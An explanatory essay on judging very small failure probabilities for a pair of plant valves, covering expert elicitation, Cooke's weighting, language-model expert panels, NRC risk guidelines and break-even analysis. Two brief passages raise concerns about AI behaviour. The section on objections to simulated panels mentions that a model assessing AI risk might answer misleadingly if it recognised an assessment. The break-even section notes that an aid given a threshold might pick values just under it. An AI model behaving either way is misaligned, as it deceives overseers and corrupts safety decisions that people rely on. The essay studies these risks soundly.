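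In tests by Jeon and colleagues, 2 of the system's 20 answers were off by more than half. This gives a first idea of the rate of such errors, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 32 per cent. If an aid's analysis of the valves had a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant that the pair would fail on 1 per cent of demands, the total failure probability would be 1.1 × 10⁻³. The engineer would have learned little more from the aid than from the record for a single valve, which already gave a limit of 1.5 × 10⁻³. The 1.1 × 10⁻³ figure is probably too pessimistic, since many errors of that size would leave the valves' failure probability far below 1 per cent. On the other hand, the tests gave the system no chance to invent an input or overlook a hazard.

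An estimate of how likely the aid is to be wrong has to come from outside the aid, such as from tests of it. If the aid is asked for this estimate, its answer is another verbalised probability that needs checking. As Ord and colleagues note, no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself flawed.

An aid can still help search for omissions. Gutfraind and Bier gave a language model a list of more than 100 ways to reduce risk and a description of a software project, then asked which ones might apply. They found the raw suggestions usually infeasible or too complex, but some were interesting, and they left the final choice to an engineer. For the valves, an engineer could ask the aid for every hazard the fault tree leaves out, with a reason for each omission, and then walk through the valve room with the list. Any listed hazard that the tree omits is worth checking. But a hazard's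 absence from the list is no evidence that it is negligible, because the aid may have overlooked it both times.

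## Ask experts, human or simulated, where data run out

The estimate of 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ for the valves depends mainly on the assumption that 5 per cent of valve failures come from shared causes (the beta factor). If a plant has no records for comparable valves, somebody has to judge that share. Structured elicitation is a procedure for collecting such judgements from experts and recording their reasons.

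It helps to ask experts about something they have a feel for. An engineer who repairs valves may well have an opinion on how likely valve B is to fail if valve A has just failed to open, even though few engineers can tell whether the two valves are more likely to fail together on 2 or on 80 demands in a million. The aid's first answer implies a 1 in 670 chance that B fails too, while the estimate of 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ implies about 1 in 19.

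### The expert panels of 1990

The 1990 study of five American plants, the NRC's *Severe Accident Risks*, used expert panels for inputs that were very uncertain, important to the risk and not covered by widely accepted data. One panel considered how often check valves fail. (A check valve lets water flow in only one direction.) The procedure had seven steps:

1. **Choosing experts.** The project set up seven panels of 3 to 10 people with recognised expertise. Members came from the nuclear industry, universities, and the NRC and its contractors.
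2. **Training.** Specialists in decision analysis taught the experts to express their knowledge as probability distributions and warned them about overconfidence. The experts practised on almanac questions with known answers.
3. **Presenting the questions.** Project staff, researchers and plant representatives presented the evidence, often over several days. The panels could add or drop questions.
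4. **Breaking the questions down.** Staff suggested ways to split each question into easier ones. The experts then had one to four months to try other ways, look for more data and run calculations.
5. **Discussion.** The experts explained their methods to one another but did not reveal their estimates, because people tend to shift their numbers towards the group's. Many changed their preliminary views after hearing the others' methods.
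6. **Private estimates.** Each expert usually met alone with two staff members, one trained in elicitation and one who knew the subject.
7. **Aggregation and review.** Staff turned each expert's answers into a distribution and averaged the distributions with equal weights. The experts checked that staff had recorded their views correctly.

The NRC acknowledged that the resulting distributions for core damage frequency were subjective because many of the inputs were. The bars in its charts therefore partly show how much the experts disagreed and how unsure they were.

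### Delphi and IDEA

In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, each expert privately gives an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the responses, the experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats. A study with three rounds typically takes three to four months.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) has two private rounds of estimates with an open discussion between them. Experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Letting them choose the confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence, but analysts then have to convert all the ranges to the same level. Suppose an expert's best guess for the beta factor is 5 per cent, with a range of 2 to 8 per cent and 70 per cent confidence. A common method multiplies the distance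 from the best guess to each end of the range by 90/70, which gives a 90 per cent range of about 1.1 to 8.9 per cent.

Stretching can fail for tail probabilities. If the best guess is 10⁻⁶ and the lowest plausible value is 10⁻⁷, the same stretch makes the lower end negative. Analysts can avoid this by stretching the logarithms instead.

### The seismic-hazard procedure

In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and EPRI each asked experts about earthquake hazards at nuclear sites in the eastern United States, and their mean estimates differed widely. In the Livermore study, one of the five ground-motion experts raised the mean considerably by giving much higher values than the others. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), led by Robert Budnitz, investigated such problems and concluded in 1997 that many of the main pitfalls were procedural rather than technical.

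The committee's procedure (SSHAC) is meant to capture the centre, body and range of the views that experts could defend. The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range includes less likely values that still have a sound technical basis. For the beta factor, the centre might be 5 per cent, with most of the probability between 1 and 10 per cent and a little as high as 30 per cent. The procedure was originally meant to represent the views of the informed technical community. Later guidance refers instead to technically defensible interpretations, so a view isn't included just because an expert holds it.

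The procedure has four levels, and a more important or more disputed question calls for a higher one.

| Level | Who builds the distribution | How they learn about other views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small team | They read the published work and data |
| 2 | A small team | They also contact the people behind the data and models |
| 3 | A larger team | They also hold workshops where experts present and challenge models |
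| 4 | Several experts or teams, each building their own, with a facilitator who combines them | They hold similar workshops |

SSHAC separates proponents, who argue for a particular model, from evaluators, who must consider all the models. A proponent can become an evaluator but must then assess rival models fairly. Evaluators must justify their conclusions in writing and often express them as weights on a logic tree. At Levels 3 and 4, reviewers follow the work as it happens, so they can object before it is finished.

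These rules make it harder for one outlying expert to determine the answer without anyone noticing. But they can't correct a mistake the whole field shares, and they don't include a test of whether the experts' distributions tend to contain the truth.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that includes such a test. In his classical model, experts first answer seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. A seed question for the valves might be how many valves of a certain make failed their tests at American plants in a given year. For each question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If the expert is well calibrated, 5 per cent of the true answers should fall below the first value, 45 per cent in each of the two middle intervals, and 5 per cent above the last.

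The calibration score measures how far the expert's results are from these shares:

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2N × I(s, p))

Here sᵢ is the share of true answers in interval i, pᵢ is the expected share, N is the number of questions, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. With 20 seed questions, two experts might do as follows:

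| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert A | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Expert B | 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0.026 |

Expert B is overconfident. Seven answers out of 20 fell outside ranges that should have missed only two.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores information:

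information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the share of a common background range that falls in interval i, and the analyst averages the result over all the questions. For small probabilities, the background range is usually logarithmic. Suppose it spans four factors of ten and both experts put their medians at its middle. Expert A, whose 5th and 95th percentiles are a tenth of the median and ten times the median, scores 0.37. Expert B, whose percentiles are about a third of the median and three times the median, scores 0.95.

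Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, so A gets 0.36 and B gets 0.024. After rescaling, the weights are 94 per cent for A and 6 per cent for B. B's narrow ranges barely help, because calibration scores can differ by orders of magnitude and information scores seldom do. Analysts can also exclude experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off, and a cut-off of 0.05 would exclude B.

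Now suppose A expects a beta factor of 10 per cent and B expects 1 per cent. The probability that both valves fail is 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ with equal weights and 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ with Cooke's weights.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

The NRC gave its experts equal weights in 1990 because many studies had found that this simple method performed best. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke compared equal weights with performance weights using 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when they used the same seed questions to set the weights and judge the result. For a fairer test, they set the weights with 80 per cent of the seed questions and judged the result on the rest. Performance weights then had the better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in 1,000 if the methods were equally good.

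Most of the advantage came from narrower ranges. On questions the researchers had held back, performance weights gave about twice as much information as equal weights but had a lower calibration score. A safety engineer may care more about whether a range contains the truth than about how narrow it is, and for that purpose the evidence doesn't favour performance weights.

Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, had earlier tested performance weights by holding back one seed question at a time, and found no significant advantage for them. Cooke objected that this test is biased. Holding back a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight for the test on that question. Holding back more questions at a time reduces this problem but leaves fewer for setting the weights.

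A harder criticism to answer is that skill on seed questions may not carry over to the question of interest. Someone who remembers maintenance statistics well may still be a poor judge of how a new valve will behave in a fire. The scores are also noisy because studies often have only 10 to 20 seed questions.

Seed questions about tail probabilities are especially hard to find. If operators worldwide had recorded 12 failures in 5 million demands on some component, an analyst could ask experts to estimate the failure rate and compare their answers with the recorded 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. But few components have such long records, and those that do hardly need expert judgement. An expert who scores well on ordinary quantities may therefore never have been tested on probabilities near one in a million.

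### How people judge tiny probabilities

Work on human extinction provides the clearest warning about tiny probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises a 2022 tournament that brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. Few participants changed their minds during months of discussion, even though the organisers paid for persuasive arguments.

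The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median answer was 5 per cent. In a follow-up survey, it asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X" after showing them ten examples, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median answer fell to 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million.

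The follow-up changed two things, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the format and how much from the examples. Several of the examples were very unlikely events, which may have pulled the answers down. The format may also have mattered, because people who answer in percentages tend to choose whole numbers, and the smallest above zero is 1 per cent. A cleaner experiment would show everyone the same examples and change only the format. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among specialists and superforecasters, but the survey didn't test either group.

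According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, a post Morris (2023) wrote with the institute, people often treat a very small probability as zero but may give it too much weight when asked to think about the event, so asking the question can change the answer. Some advocates of precaution conclude that if forecasters can't tell 0.001 per cent from 0.000001 per cent, society should treat the lower figure as if it were the higher one. For the valves, that would mean treating an expert's 10⁻⁸ as 10⁻⁵.

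Morris and the institute planned to test whether skilled forecasters could give consistent answers about tiny probabilities, and whether their answers would be accurate in simulated worlds where researchers know the truth. They also planned to ask for comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than the risk of being struck by lightning. A reader suggested asking for the order of magnitude first, then a more precise figure.

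An engineer can use the same ideas for the valves. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends expected frequencies for probabilities below 1 per cent and warns against changing the denominator, because people may think that 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. The engineer could ask an expert for the number of joint failures in ten million demands and, on another day, for the number of years between failures if the valves are used monthly. Answers of "20 failures" and "1,000 years" imply probabilities of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 8 × 10⁻⁵ per demand, and the expert should see both before choosing a final answer.

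Tiny probabilities are also hard to average. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's forecasts, reports a geometric mean of 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the annual risk of extinction from AI and a 5th percentile of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, about 4,500 times lower. Both figures leave out forecasts of zero, because a single zero makes a geometric mean zero. One high estimate can determine an ordinary mean, as it can in an ensemble. If four experts say 10⁻⁶ and a fifth says 10⁻³, the mean is 2 × 10⁻⁴, the geometric mean is 4 × 10⁻⁶ and the median is 10⁻⁶. The engineer should find out why the fifth expert's estimate is so much higher before choosing among these.

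### Language models on the panel

Language models can simulate a full panel of experts within minutes. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) used them in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* because few people are experts in both AI and the risks it might create. A company with a new software-controlled valve may also struggle to find people who know both the software and the mechanics.

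In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tested an early version of a simulated expert panel, using 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They gave the copies roles such as "Economist - Macroeconomics" and asked them to forecast 100 events whose outcomes were known but came after the model's training data ended. The copies revised their forecasts for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation fell below 10 percentage points. Forecasts tended to be wrong more often when the copies disagreed more, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.053).

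The simulated panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on these questions, partly because it gave less extreme probabilities. This could be harmful for tail probabilities, where the right answer is extreme. The stopping rule wouldn't work for tail probabilities either. If half the panel said one in a million and half said 5 per cent, the standard deviation would be 2.5 percentage points, which would count as agreement under the rule.

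*Scalable Delphi* describes a more thorough test, in which simulated panels predicted how often AI agents succeed at computer-security tasks. Each panel had five members with different invented backgrounds, all running on the same language model. For each prediction, the researchers hid one agent's result and showed the panel the others, along with descriptions of the agents and tasks. The table gives the average error in percentage points for two of the five models they tested.

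| Set of tasks | Agents | Tasks | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Guessing the average of the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 10 | 40 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 20 | 40 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 23 | 1,507 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The panels relied heavily on prior knowledge of the agents. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and tasks, the average correlation between predictions and results within each type of task fell to 0.30 on BountyBench and below zero on the other two sets. A panel could do just as badly with an unfamiliar valve. The largest error on CyberGym was for a hidden agent that was better than every agent the panel had seen. The tests used a single round of estimates, so they don't show whether discussion helps.

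### Comparing simulated panels with human ones

The researchers then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, two human panels had estimated how likely an attacker was to develop working malware with help from AI. The panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by only 5.0 points. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates and differed from the same panel by 12.8.

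The second study covered ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Both simulated panels gave surprisingly low figures for the size of a ransom. Their written reasons showed that most panellists had multiplied two figures from the instructions, a 30 per cent chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, although the question concerned only victims who pay. After the researchers clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 per cent of the human median. An engineer can therefore use a simulated panel to find an unclear question, reword it and ask it again before taking up real experts' time.

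In the third study, from 2019, 22 specialists used Cooke's method to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. The new comparison weighted the 14 usable sets of human answers equally. For 2050 with strong warming, the human median was 120 millimetres, while both simulated panels gave about 65. The 2019 study's own median, which weighted the specialists by performance, was also close to 120 millimetres, so the choice of weights doesn't explain the gap. For 2300, the two language models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The models may have been trained on the 2019 study, which makes the difference between their results and its results more striking.

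A simulated panel is also easy to consult again when new data arrive. When the researchers added ice measurements from after the original study, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11 to 28 per cent. We don't yet know whether the lower medians are more accurate, because they are estimates of sea level in 2050. An engineer could repeat the questions about the valves each year, adding the latest maintenance records.

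In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) compared nine human security experts with five simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The humans followed the IDEA protocol and gave about 50 estimates each for a ransomware attack on a small company. The simulated experts gave one round of estimates, because further rounds had made little difference in earlier trials.

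For the probability that each attack step succeeds, the simulated estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 per cent away. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps compound because the total risk is calculated by multiplying the quantities together. If three of them were each 70 per cent lower, their product would be 37 times lower. In some cases, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times higher than the simulated ones.

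The human answers weren't a perfect standard either. One expert apparently didn't notice the starting value and gave a figure three times lower, and another gave the same answer whatever the AI could do. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, which would be reasonable. The correlation between disagreement and range width varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

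### Objections to simulated panels

Simulated experts with different invented biographies are not independent if they all run on the same language model. In the ransomware study, panellists with different backgrounds but the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while panellists with the same background but different models differed by 4.8. After discussion, the first gap shrank to 0.5 points and the second was still 4.4. An engineer who wants a variety of views should use several language models and keep the first-round answers. This may not be enough, since different models can share training data and make the same mistakes.

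Simulated experts also handle uncertainty badly. Murray and colleagues found that simulated experts varied less than people and set their ranges less consistently. As the imagined AI became more capable, the human distributions for total risk developed heavier tails, which makes sense for systems nobody had seen, while the simulated distributions showed no clear pattern. In some other scenarios, the estimated risk fell when attackers gained AI tools, partly because the model replaced a wide, lopsided range with a narrower, more symmetric one. As with the valves, a narrower range tends to lower the mean, so false confidence can make a system look safer.

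In *Scalable Delphi*, the panellists' ranges contained the true value in 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The researchers hadn't asked for 90 per cent ranges. If they had, and misses fell evenly above and below the ranges, Cooke's calibration score over 20 seed questions would be 0.62 for a panellist whose ranges held 80 per cent of the answers. For a panellist whose ranges held 40 per cent, the score would be about 0.000001, which would give that panellist practically no weight.

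*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports two further concerns from a workshop of 22 specialists. The first is that a language model estimating the risks of AI is assessing systems of its own kind, and a capable model might give misleading answers if it recognised that it was part of an assessment. This matters less for valves, unless the valve's controller contains a language model. The second is legitimacy. A regulator may accept a named engineer's judgement more readily than a model's because the engineer has professional standing, even if the model has the better record.

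Agreement with human experts is also weaker evidence than it seems. The human panels in the malware study were 16.6 points apart, so at least one must have been far from the true value. A model trained on the same textbooks the experts studied can reproduce their shared errors. Jackson and colleagues therefore consider calibration against known outcomes an unresolved problem and recommend combining simulated estimates with human oversight.

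### Has anyone tested this at one in a million?

None of these studies tests a simulated panel on probabilities near one in a million. The closest evidence comes from the security tasks, but the number of tasks limits how low a measured success rate above zero can be. With 40 tasks, the lowest is 2.5 per cent. With CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, it is 0.07 per cent, about 660 times higher than one in a million. The ransomware comparison has no known answers, and the ice-sheet study asked for quantities in millimetres rather than about rare events.

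The record for people isn't much better, since Cooke's seed questions seldom involve such small numbers and the extinction forecasts have no outcomes to check. But a panel can estimate the steps that lead to a failure instead of judging one in a million directly. For the valves, it can estimate how often the second fails when the first has failed, and use that to calculate the chance that both fail. This replaces a kind of judgment that nobody has tested with one closer to ordinary experience, although errors in the separate estimates still multiply. If a panel's estimates for four steps of an accident were each too low by a factor of two, the result would be 16 times too low.

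A company could test both kinds of panel with questions about its own equipment. It could draw 20 questions from maintenance records that neither the engineers nor the language models have seen, such as how many of last year's valve failures disabled a second valve, and score everyone's ranges with Cooke's method. The scores could show whose ranges to distrust before anyone uses their ranges for the beta factor, though 20 questions wouldn't show who can judge a one-in-a-million probability.

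## Test whether the uncertainty could change the decision

An engineer could keep refining the estimate for the valves for months. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the decision. Suppose the company will accept the pair if its probability of failure is no more than 10⁻⁴ per demand, or one failure in 10,000 demands. This probability is the acceptance threshold, above which the decision would be different.

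| What the estimate allows for | Probability that both valves fail | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the aid's multiplication | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| Uncertainty about the valves' failure probability | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| Common causes, with a beta factor of 5 per cent | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| A 1 per cent chance that the analysis is flawed | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | No |

The first two corrections raise the estimate about 35-fold without changing the decision. The last one only roughly doubles it, but the pair then fails the test.

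### Key assumptions

PRA analysts call an assumption "key" if a credible alternative could change the decision. EPRI points out that an assumption is key only in relation to a particular decision. The beta factor is key for the valves because a value of 10 per cent would raise the estimate to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. If the threshold were 10⁻³, the beta factor would have to reach about 67 per cent to change the decision, and the engineer could stop worrying about it.

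Nearly every assumption would be key if analysts had to consider every conceivable alternative. Drouin and colleagues count an alternative as credible if it has a sound technical basis. EPRI also requires that specialists broadly accept the alternative and that its basis be at least as sound as the original assumption's. EPRI's definition leaves analysts fewer alternatives to consider, but it could exclude a correct warning that few specialists yet share.

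Analysts can shorten the list by assuming that an event is certain to happen. If the result still meets the limit, no assumption about the probability of that event can be key by itself. In an example from Drouin and colleagues, a plant has a core damage frequency of 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ per year and a limit of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, so analysts can set aside any event that would multiply the frequency by less than about 1.7 if it were certain to happen. They can't set aside the valve failures this way. If valve A always failed, the system would fail whenever valve B did. That would happen on 0.0015 of demands, which is 15 times the threshold.

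Analysts then rerun the model with realistic alternatives for the assumptions that remain. EPRI suggests using the 5th and 95th percentiles of an input, using published values, or changing the input by a factor of 2 to 10. Drouin and colleagues warn that such factors mean little without a reason for choosing them. If the result of a rerun exceeds the limit, EPRI expects the analyst to explain why the original assumption is still better. An analyst who can't explain this should propose a safeguard.

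### How close the result is to the limit

The closer a result comes to the limit, the more justification the NRC's staff require. Drouin and colleagues divide results into four regimes.

| Regime | Mean result | What the staff look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below the guideline by a factor of about ten or more | An argument, in words or numbers, that using the same data for several components doesn't affect the result, and a plan to monitor the equipment. They generally don't audit the model. |
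| 2 | Within a factor of ten, but not close to the guideline | Similar evidence, with closer attention to problems that peer reviewers found. An audit is unlikely. |
| 3 | Slightly below or slightly above the guideline | A numerical assessment of the shared data, and extra safeguards. They would probably audit the most important parts of the model. |
| 4 | Clearly above the guideline | A reduction in the plant's overall risk, or a more realistic analysis if the first was pessimistic. They typically reject other applications. |

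If the company applied these regimes to its own threshold, the estimates of 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ and 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ would fall in Regime 1. The common-cause estimate of 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ would fall in Regime 3 because it is only 20 per cent below the threshold. The estimate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ would fall in Regime 3 or 4, depending on what counts as "slightly" above it.

The mean determines the regime, so the estimate of 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ stays in Regime 1 even though the 95th percentile of its distribution, 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, would be in Regime 2. The staff look more closely at the distribution when the mean is near the guideline.

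This approach saves effort, but it gives underestimates less review. The aid's first answer was too low by a factor of about 35 compared with the common-cause estimate, and that error would give it the lightest review. NRC staff have some protection against this because they also check whether the model's scope and quality suit the decision. An engineer using an aid should do the same before relying on how far the answer is from the threshold.

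### The current American guidelines

The NRC publishes numerical guidelines for companies that want to change how a plant is designed or run. The table lists its guidelines for core damage frequency, from Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018).

| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | The NRC's response |
|---|---|
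| Less than 10⁻⁶ | Considers the change, usually without requiring a figure for the plant's total |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Considers the change only if the company can reasonably show that the total is below 10⁻⁴ |
| More than 10⁻⁵ | Doesn't normally consider the change |

A change that clearly lowers the frequency satisfies the guideline. If there are signs that a plant's total is well above 10⁻⁴, the NRC wants the company to look for ways to reduce it, even when the proposed increase is very small. Separate guidelines for large early releases of radioactive material are ten times lower.

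The NRC describes the boundaries as approximate and "intentionally blurry", because PRA results aren't precise enough to put a change firmly on one side. So it can accept a result slightly over a boundary if the company has good arguments. Companies don't have that freedom when they approve their own changes. The NRC also says it could in theory have allowed larger increases, but chose a stricter policy because of the uncertainties and because new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry.

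These limits are per reactor-year, so the engineer can't compare them directly with a probability per demand. Suppose an emergency requiring the valves happens once in ten years and damages the core if both fail. The plant wants to test the valves every three months instead of every month. Under the fixed-chance model of a standby valve, the change doesn't raise the core damage frequency. Under the steady-rate model, the pair's failure probability rises from 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, so the core damage frequency rises by about 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ per year, more than the NRC would normally consider. The choice between the two models is therefore a key assumption. EPRI reaches the same view in a similar example, where a plant wants to test a high-pressure cooling pump less often.

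The 2018 guide was still the latest version in February 2026, according to the NRC's list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*. It may soon be used more widely. A proposed NRC rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let companies use calculated changes in risk to show that some plant changes don't need the agency's prior approval. Companies would still have to preserve safety margins and several layers of defence. In August 2026, the agency also asked for comments on its *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2026), which covers how its staff should review risk assessments.

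### Break-even analysis

Instead of trying several values for an assumption, an analyst can calculate the value at which the decision changes. Drouin and colleagues call this a "transitional" probability. For the chance q that the analysis of the valves is flawed, using the earlier assumption that the pair would then fail on 1 per cent of demands, the calculation is:

(1 − q) × 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ + q × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴

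q = (2.0 × 10⁻⁵) / (0.01 − 0.00008) ≈ 0.002

A 0.2 per cent chance of a serious flaw is enough to reach the threshold. The table gives the break-even point for each of three assumptions, varied one at a time.

| Assumption | Value behind the 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the analysis is flawed | 0 | 0.2% |
| Beta factor | 5% | 6.3% |
| Mean failure probability of one valve | 0.0015 | 0.0018 |

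The engineer now only has to decide whether the chance of a flaw is below 0.2 per cent. The pair fails the test at both 0.5 and 5 per cent, so the engineer doesn't have to choose between those estimates. The evidence on errors in published science and routine calculations made anything from 0.1 to 10 per cent plausible, so the engineer would need a good reason to conclude that the chance is below 0.2 per cent.

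The break-even chance of a flaw also depends on how likely the pair is to fail if the analysis is flawed. If that probability were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the break-even chance would rise to about 2.2 per cent.

Break-even points also make it easier to cheat. Someone who knows that the limit for the beta factor is 6.3 per cent can find reasons to settle on 6 per cent, and an aid given the threshold might do the same. The engineer should therefore record each value and the reason for it before comparing the result with the threshold.

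### Why one change at a time isn't enough

Two assumptions that each look harmless can still change the decision together, and near the threshold even small changes are enough.

| Beta factor | Mean failure probability of one valve | Probability that both fail | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0015 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| 6% | 0.0015 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| 5% | 0.0017 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
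| 6% | 0.0017 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | No |

An analyst who tested each change separately would conclude that neither was key.

The joint effect can also be larger than the sum of the separate effects, because PRA multiplies probabilities. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a plant that has lost power, which operators can restore by reconnecting to the grid or repairing the emergency diesel generators. Suppose each attempt fails one time in ten, independently of the other, so both fail one time in 100. Doubling either failure probability raises this to 2 in 100, but doubling both raises it to 4 in 100.

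The same problem affects the screening step. Each of two backup systems may pass when the analyst assumes that it alone always fails, because the other still works. Drouin and colleagues therefore advise giving all the events that depend on the same assumption a probability of 1 at the same time and recalculating the whole model.

Testing every combination of assumptions is impractical, since 20 assumptions with two options each give more than a million combinations. EPRI suggests combining assumptions that share a cause or appear in the same cut set. It also recommends some broad tests, such as setting every common-cause probability in the model to its 95th percentile at once. EPRI expects errors in different assumptions to cancel out to some extent if the original model is realistic. That is reasonable for a whole plant, but the errors in the aid's first answer did not cancel, because omitting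 common causes, shared data and possible flaws each made the answer too low.

### Choosing without a defensible distribution

Sometimes nobody can defend a probability for the assumption that matters most. Suppose that the valves are a new design and the engineer can't say how likely they are to share a fault. The company will use the pair monthly for ten years, or 120 times, and a system failure would cost $10 million. It has three options:

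- **Keep the pair** as it is.
- **Add a third valve** of a different design for $200,000, which would prevent 90 per cent of system failures.
- **Inspect first** for $20,000, and add the third valve only if the inspection finds a shared fault. Assume for now that it always finds one if it exists.

The table gives the expected cost of each option for three failure probabilities. The highest probability applies if a shared fault makes both valves fail whenever one does.

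| Option | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ (independent valves) | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ (some common causes) | 1.5 × 10⁻³ (shared fault) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the pair | $7,000 | $96,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Add a third valve | $201,000 | $210,000 | $380,000 |
| Inspect first | $27,000 | $116,000 | $400,000 |

**Expected utility** means choosing the option with the best average outcome, weighted by probability. If the company cares only about expected cost and uses its best guess of 8.0 × 10⁻⁵, it keeps the pair. This rule weighs costs against benefits consistently and is easy to apply. But the best guess leaves out a possible shared fault, which could cost the company $1.8 million. Supporters of expected utility can reply that the company should assign the shared fault a probability instead of ignoring it, but nobody can justify a particular value for that probability.

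**Maxmin expected utility**, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989, uses a set of probabilities instead of one. The company works out each option's expected outcome under every probability in the set, then chooses the option whose worst expected outcome is best. Here the company adds the third valve, which limits the expected cost to $380,000 whichever of the three probabilities is right.

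The usual objection is that this rule is too cautious. If the only alternative were to keep the pair, the company would pay up to $1.62 million for the third valve, however unlikely the shared fault was. If the chance of a shared fault were one in 1,000 and the failure probability were otherwise 8.0 × 10⁻⁵, the valve would save only about $88,000 on average. The choice also depends on which probabilities belong in the set. If the set left out the shared fault, the company would keep the pair under the same rule.

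Lempert and colleagues recommend **robust decision making** for deep uncertainty. It starts from the options instead of the probabilities. Analysts test each option in many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and try to improve it. Keeping the pair does badly only if there is a shared fault, which suggests checking for one. Inspecting first is never the cheapest option in the table, but it costs at most $20,000 more than the cheapest.

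This approach can reveal an option that nobody had considered, but it takes more work and has no fixed rule for deciding whether an option does well enough. Analysts also have to decide which futures deserve attention, which is hard without a rough idea of their probability. The result can also depend on optimistic assumptions. If the inspection missed half of all shared faults, inspecting first would cost about $1.1 million on average when a shared fault existed, far more than adding the valve immediately.

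Break-even analysis can reduce the disagreement between these rules. If the inspection is perfect, inspecting first has the lowest expected cost as long as the chance of a shared fault is between about 1.4 and 82 per cent. The company needs a more precise estimate only if it thinks the chance may be outside that range.

A company can design a change to avoid the main uncertainties. It can also introduce the change gradually and monitor the results, which the NRC expects under its guide when the uncertainty is large.

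### When an aid should give a bound or no number

A decision aid should request the failure probability at which the decision would change, because it can't determine whether its uncertainty matters without that threshold. Its report should then depend on the evidence.

| What the aid knows | What it should give |
|---|---|
| The inputs have sources, and all credible alternatives lead to the same decision | An estimate with a range |
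| It can't defend an estimate, but an upper limit settles the decision | The upper limit |
| Credible alternatives lead to different decisions, and nobody can defend weights for them | The result of each alternative and the break-even point, without a single figure |
| The event or its units are unclear, or no relevant data exist | No number, and a request for what is missing |

The NRC's guide accepts a simple bound when the result is very small compared with the limit. Here, the record of a single valve gives an upper bound of 0.0015. If the threshold were one in 100, this bound would show that the pair is acceptable, and the aid wouldn't need to estimate the beta factor. With a threshold of 10⁻⁴, the bound is too high to show that the pair is acceptable, but it doesn't show that the pair is unacceptable either.

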